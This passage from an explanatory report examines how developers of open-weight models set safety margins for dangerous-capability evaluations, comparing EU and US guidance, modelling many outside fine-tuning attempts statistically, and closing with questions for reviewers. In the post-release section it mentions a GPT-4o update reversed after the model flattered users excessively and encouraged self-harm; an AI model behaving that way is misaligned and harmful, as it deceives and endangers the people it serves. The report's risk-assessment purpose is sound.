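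The margin also has to last longer for an open-weight model, because it has to cover every improvement that outsiders will ever make. METR's margin had to last only until the next evaluation, when the developer could reassess the model and restrict it if necessary.

More recent advice ties the margin to uncertainty but gives no formula. A framework that METR (2025) posted in August applies safety margins "based on uncertainty levels", and METR's November revision, which draws on the European Union's rules, calls for "appropriate safety margins". Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), a guide to automated tests, treats elicitation experiments as part of running an evaluation.

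### What regulators and developers ask for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the most detailed official requirements. Independent experts drafted it to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission describes it as a voluntary tool and its safety chapter as relevant only to a few providers of the most advanced models. Companies that sign it commit to "state-of-the-art" elicitation, including fine-tuning, and to a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation, later improvements in capability and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Given that last commitment, a reviewer can reasonably ask how far outsiders' results exceeded the developer's earlier estimates.

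US federal guidance is less settled. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a second draft of voluntary guidance, advises developers to get the best performance they can through prompting, software and fine-tuning. NIST (2026), the institute's parent agency, has since sought comments on a separate draft about automated benchmark tests.

Both the EU Code and the US draft mention the number of attackers, but not where they set the standard for elicitation.

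| Document | Where the words appear | Operative words | One actor or many |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Elicitation | "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" | Several actors, but only their ability |
| EU Code | Sources of risk | "potential number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors" | Many |
| US draft | Evaluation | "resources that could be applied by a threat actor" | One |
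| US draft | Risk assessment | "the number of malicious actors that may exist" | Many |

A developer could match the ability of every likely attacker, as the Code requires, and still elicit less than the best of 200 attackers would. Both documents also count only malicious actors, which leaves out harmless specialists who publish their models. Still, a reviewer could reasonably read the Code as requiring an estimate of the maximum capability. Its glossary, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines elicitation as work that helps to measure the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained", without restricting who attains them. A developer must also describe its safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for releasing the model would no longer hold. One such condition could be that more than 40 serious fine-tuning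 attempts are made.

For gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues simulated "a realistic adversary" with a large budget, which represents one capable actor. The framework that Tse and colleagues wrote with the developer Z.AI comes closer to the real problem because it treats the modified versions of a model as a distribution.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the Code's elicitation standard with the methods that eight developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, reported for particular models. In one entry, a developer gets credit for reporting whether a model succeeded within five tries, but repeated tries by one finished model are no substitute for separate fine-tuning attempts.

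### What can follow release

Under Clymer's proposal for repeated evaluations, a developer divides the time after release into short periods, assumes that conditions stay fixed within each one, and tests the model again in each. If the model is closed, the developer can act on a bad result. Casper and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI reversed after outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss, because anyone can download its weights and keep using them.

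The EU Code has the same limitation. Developers must update their safety reports when further training materially changes what a model can do, or when better evaluation methods appear. If the risk becomes unacceptable, their options include withdrawing or recalling the model, but neither is possible once people have copies. Monitoring, as the Code defines it, also ends when the developer stops offering the model, even if outsiders are still fine-tuning it.

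Repeating the evaluation is still worthwhile. A bad result can warn the people who would have to defend against misuse and keep the developer from releasing a stronger model based on the same mistaken estimate.

Staged access is more useful because it comes before the weights are published, which can't be undone. The developer first lets outsiders fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, as Thinking Machines Lab did with Inkling 2 Small, and publishes the weights later. The EU Code lists initially withholding the weights as one possible safeguard. The outsiders' attempts produce real scores, and the developer can use them to estimate the average and spread. Casper and colleagues note that a developer offering this access would usually not want to restrict the training data, since it wants to see realistic misuse.

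A short trial, however, includes only a small share of the attempts that will eventually be made. If 40 of an eventual 200 exchangeable attempts take place during the trial, there is a 20% chance that the best of the 200 is among them. People with criminal plans also have good reason to wait for the weights, which they can modify unobserved. The trial is therefore better for estimating how ordinary specialists will score than for finding the highest score.

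Developers could also release a model in a form that outsiders cannot fully control. In a split deployment, for example, users run part of the model while the developer keeps the rest on its servers. Casper and colleagues report that nobody yet understands well how easily an attacker could reconstruct the hidden part of a large model. Developers could instead encrypt the model so that it needs their help to run, but this is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, far smaller than gpt-oss-120b.

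Once the weights are public, the developer can watch for derivatives. The EU Code suggests following software repositories, public forums and community leaderboards. Researchers can sometimes work out a model's ancestry from its parameters alone, which helps when an uploader hasn't named the original. The developer can also learn from government testing, such as the 2026 assessments of the open-weight models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

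Monitoring derivative models can show that a forecast was too low but can't confirm that it was right, because the most worrying attempts are the least likely to appear in public. Hosting sites can remove dangerous versions they find, but Casper and colleagues point out that the sites struggle to identify such models reliably, and people may have copied a model before a site removes it.

### The argument from added risk

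OpenAI responds that the marginal risk is small because gpt-oss adds little to what other open models already allow. Wallace and colleagues relied on this comparison more than OpenAI had in earlier releases because a developer can do little after publishing a model's weights. The U.S. AI Safety Institute also limits its guidance to the additional risk a model introduces.

The reply is good when an equally capable model is already available, since withholding the new one would protect nobody. It depends on fine-tuning both models with equal effort. OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model, but this makes the added risk look larger.

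A new model can add risk even if it is no more capable than an existing one. Suppose 40 outsiders independently fine-tune an existing model, and their scores average 50, with a standard deviation of 4 and a normal tail. The chance that at least one reaches 60 is 22%. If a new model with the same average attracts another 40 independent attempts, the chance that someone reaches 60 with either model rises to 39%. If the original 40 outsiders switch to the new model instead, the chance stays at 22%. The developer therefore has to consider whether its release will attract new people, perhaps because the model is cheaper to run or easier to fine-tune.

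Small additions can also accumulate, as Wallace and colleagues warn. In the next table, each release raises the average outside score by two points, and each model gets 40 attempts.

| Release | Outside average | Chance that one of 40 attempts reaches 60 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 44 | 0.1% |
| Second | 46 | 0.9% |
| Third | 48 | 5% |
| Fourth | 50 | 22% |
| Fifth | 52 | 60% |

Every developer in this sequence could truthfully call its model only slightly better than the last one. The increase in risk is small at first and then very large, because each equal step in the average moves a larger share of the distribution over the threshold. Comparing each model with a fixed earlier baseline, as well as with the latest release, would show the trend.

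The EU Code relaxes some requirements for a model that scores no higher than a "safe reference model", and lets developers disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The reference model must either predate the Code or have gone through the full assessment itself, which partly guards against a long chain of barely assessed models. An absolute danger threshold is still necessary. A developer whose safety claim is that its model adds little risk should say so, instead of presenting the claim as proof that the model lacks a dangerous capability.

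### Questions for a reviewer

| Question | Answer that should cause concern |
|---|---|
| What does the claim say about outside attempts? | Nothing. It gives only the developer's score. |
| When did the developer set the danger threshold, and can the reviewer see it? | After the runs, or the developer won't disclose it. |
| Whose attempts count? | Only those of people who intend harm, although specialists are likely to publish their models. |
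| How many attempts does the developer expect, and over what period? | A single figure, taken from an earlier model's first few months. |
| What varied between the developer's runs? | Only the random seed, or one team designed every recipe. |
| How does the developer know that it is better than outsiders? | It cites its budget and reputation, and has no scores from independent teams. |
| Which tails did it try, and how far apart are the forecasts? | One tail, or a formula that can't exceed the highest score observed. |
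| Did it retest the best runs on fresh questions? | No, or the test is too small to tell 55 from 60. |
| How far did outsiders exceed its estimates for earlier models? | Nobody checked, or the gap was larger than the present safety margin. |
| How did it choose the safety margin? | It used the same number of points as last time, whatever the number of attempts. |
| If the argument is about added risk, what is the comparison? | Only the most recent open model, or models that nobody fine-tuned with equal effort. |
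| What will the developer do if an outsider crosses the threshold? | Withdraw the weights. |
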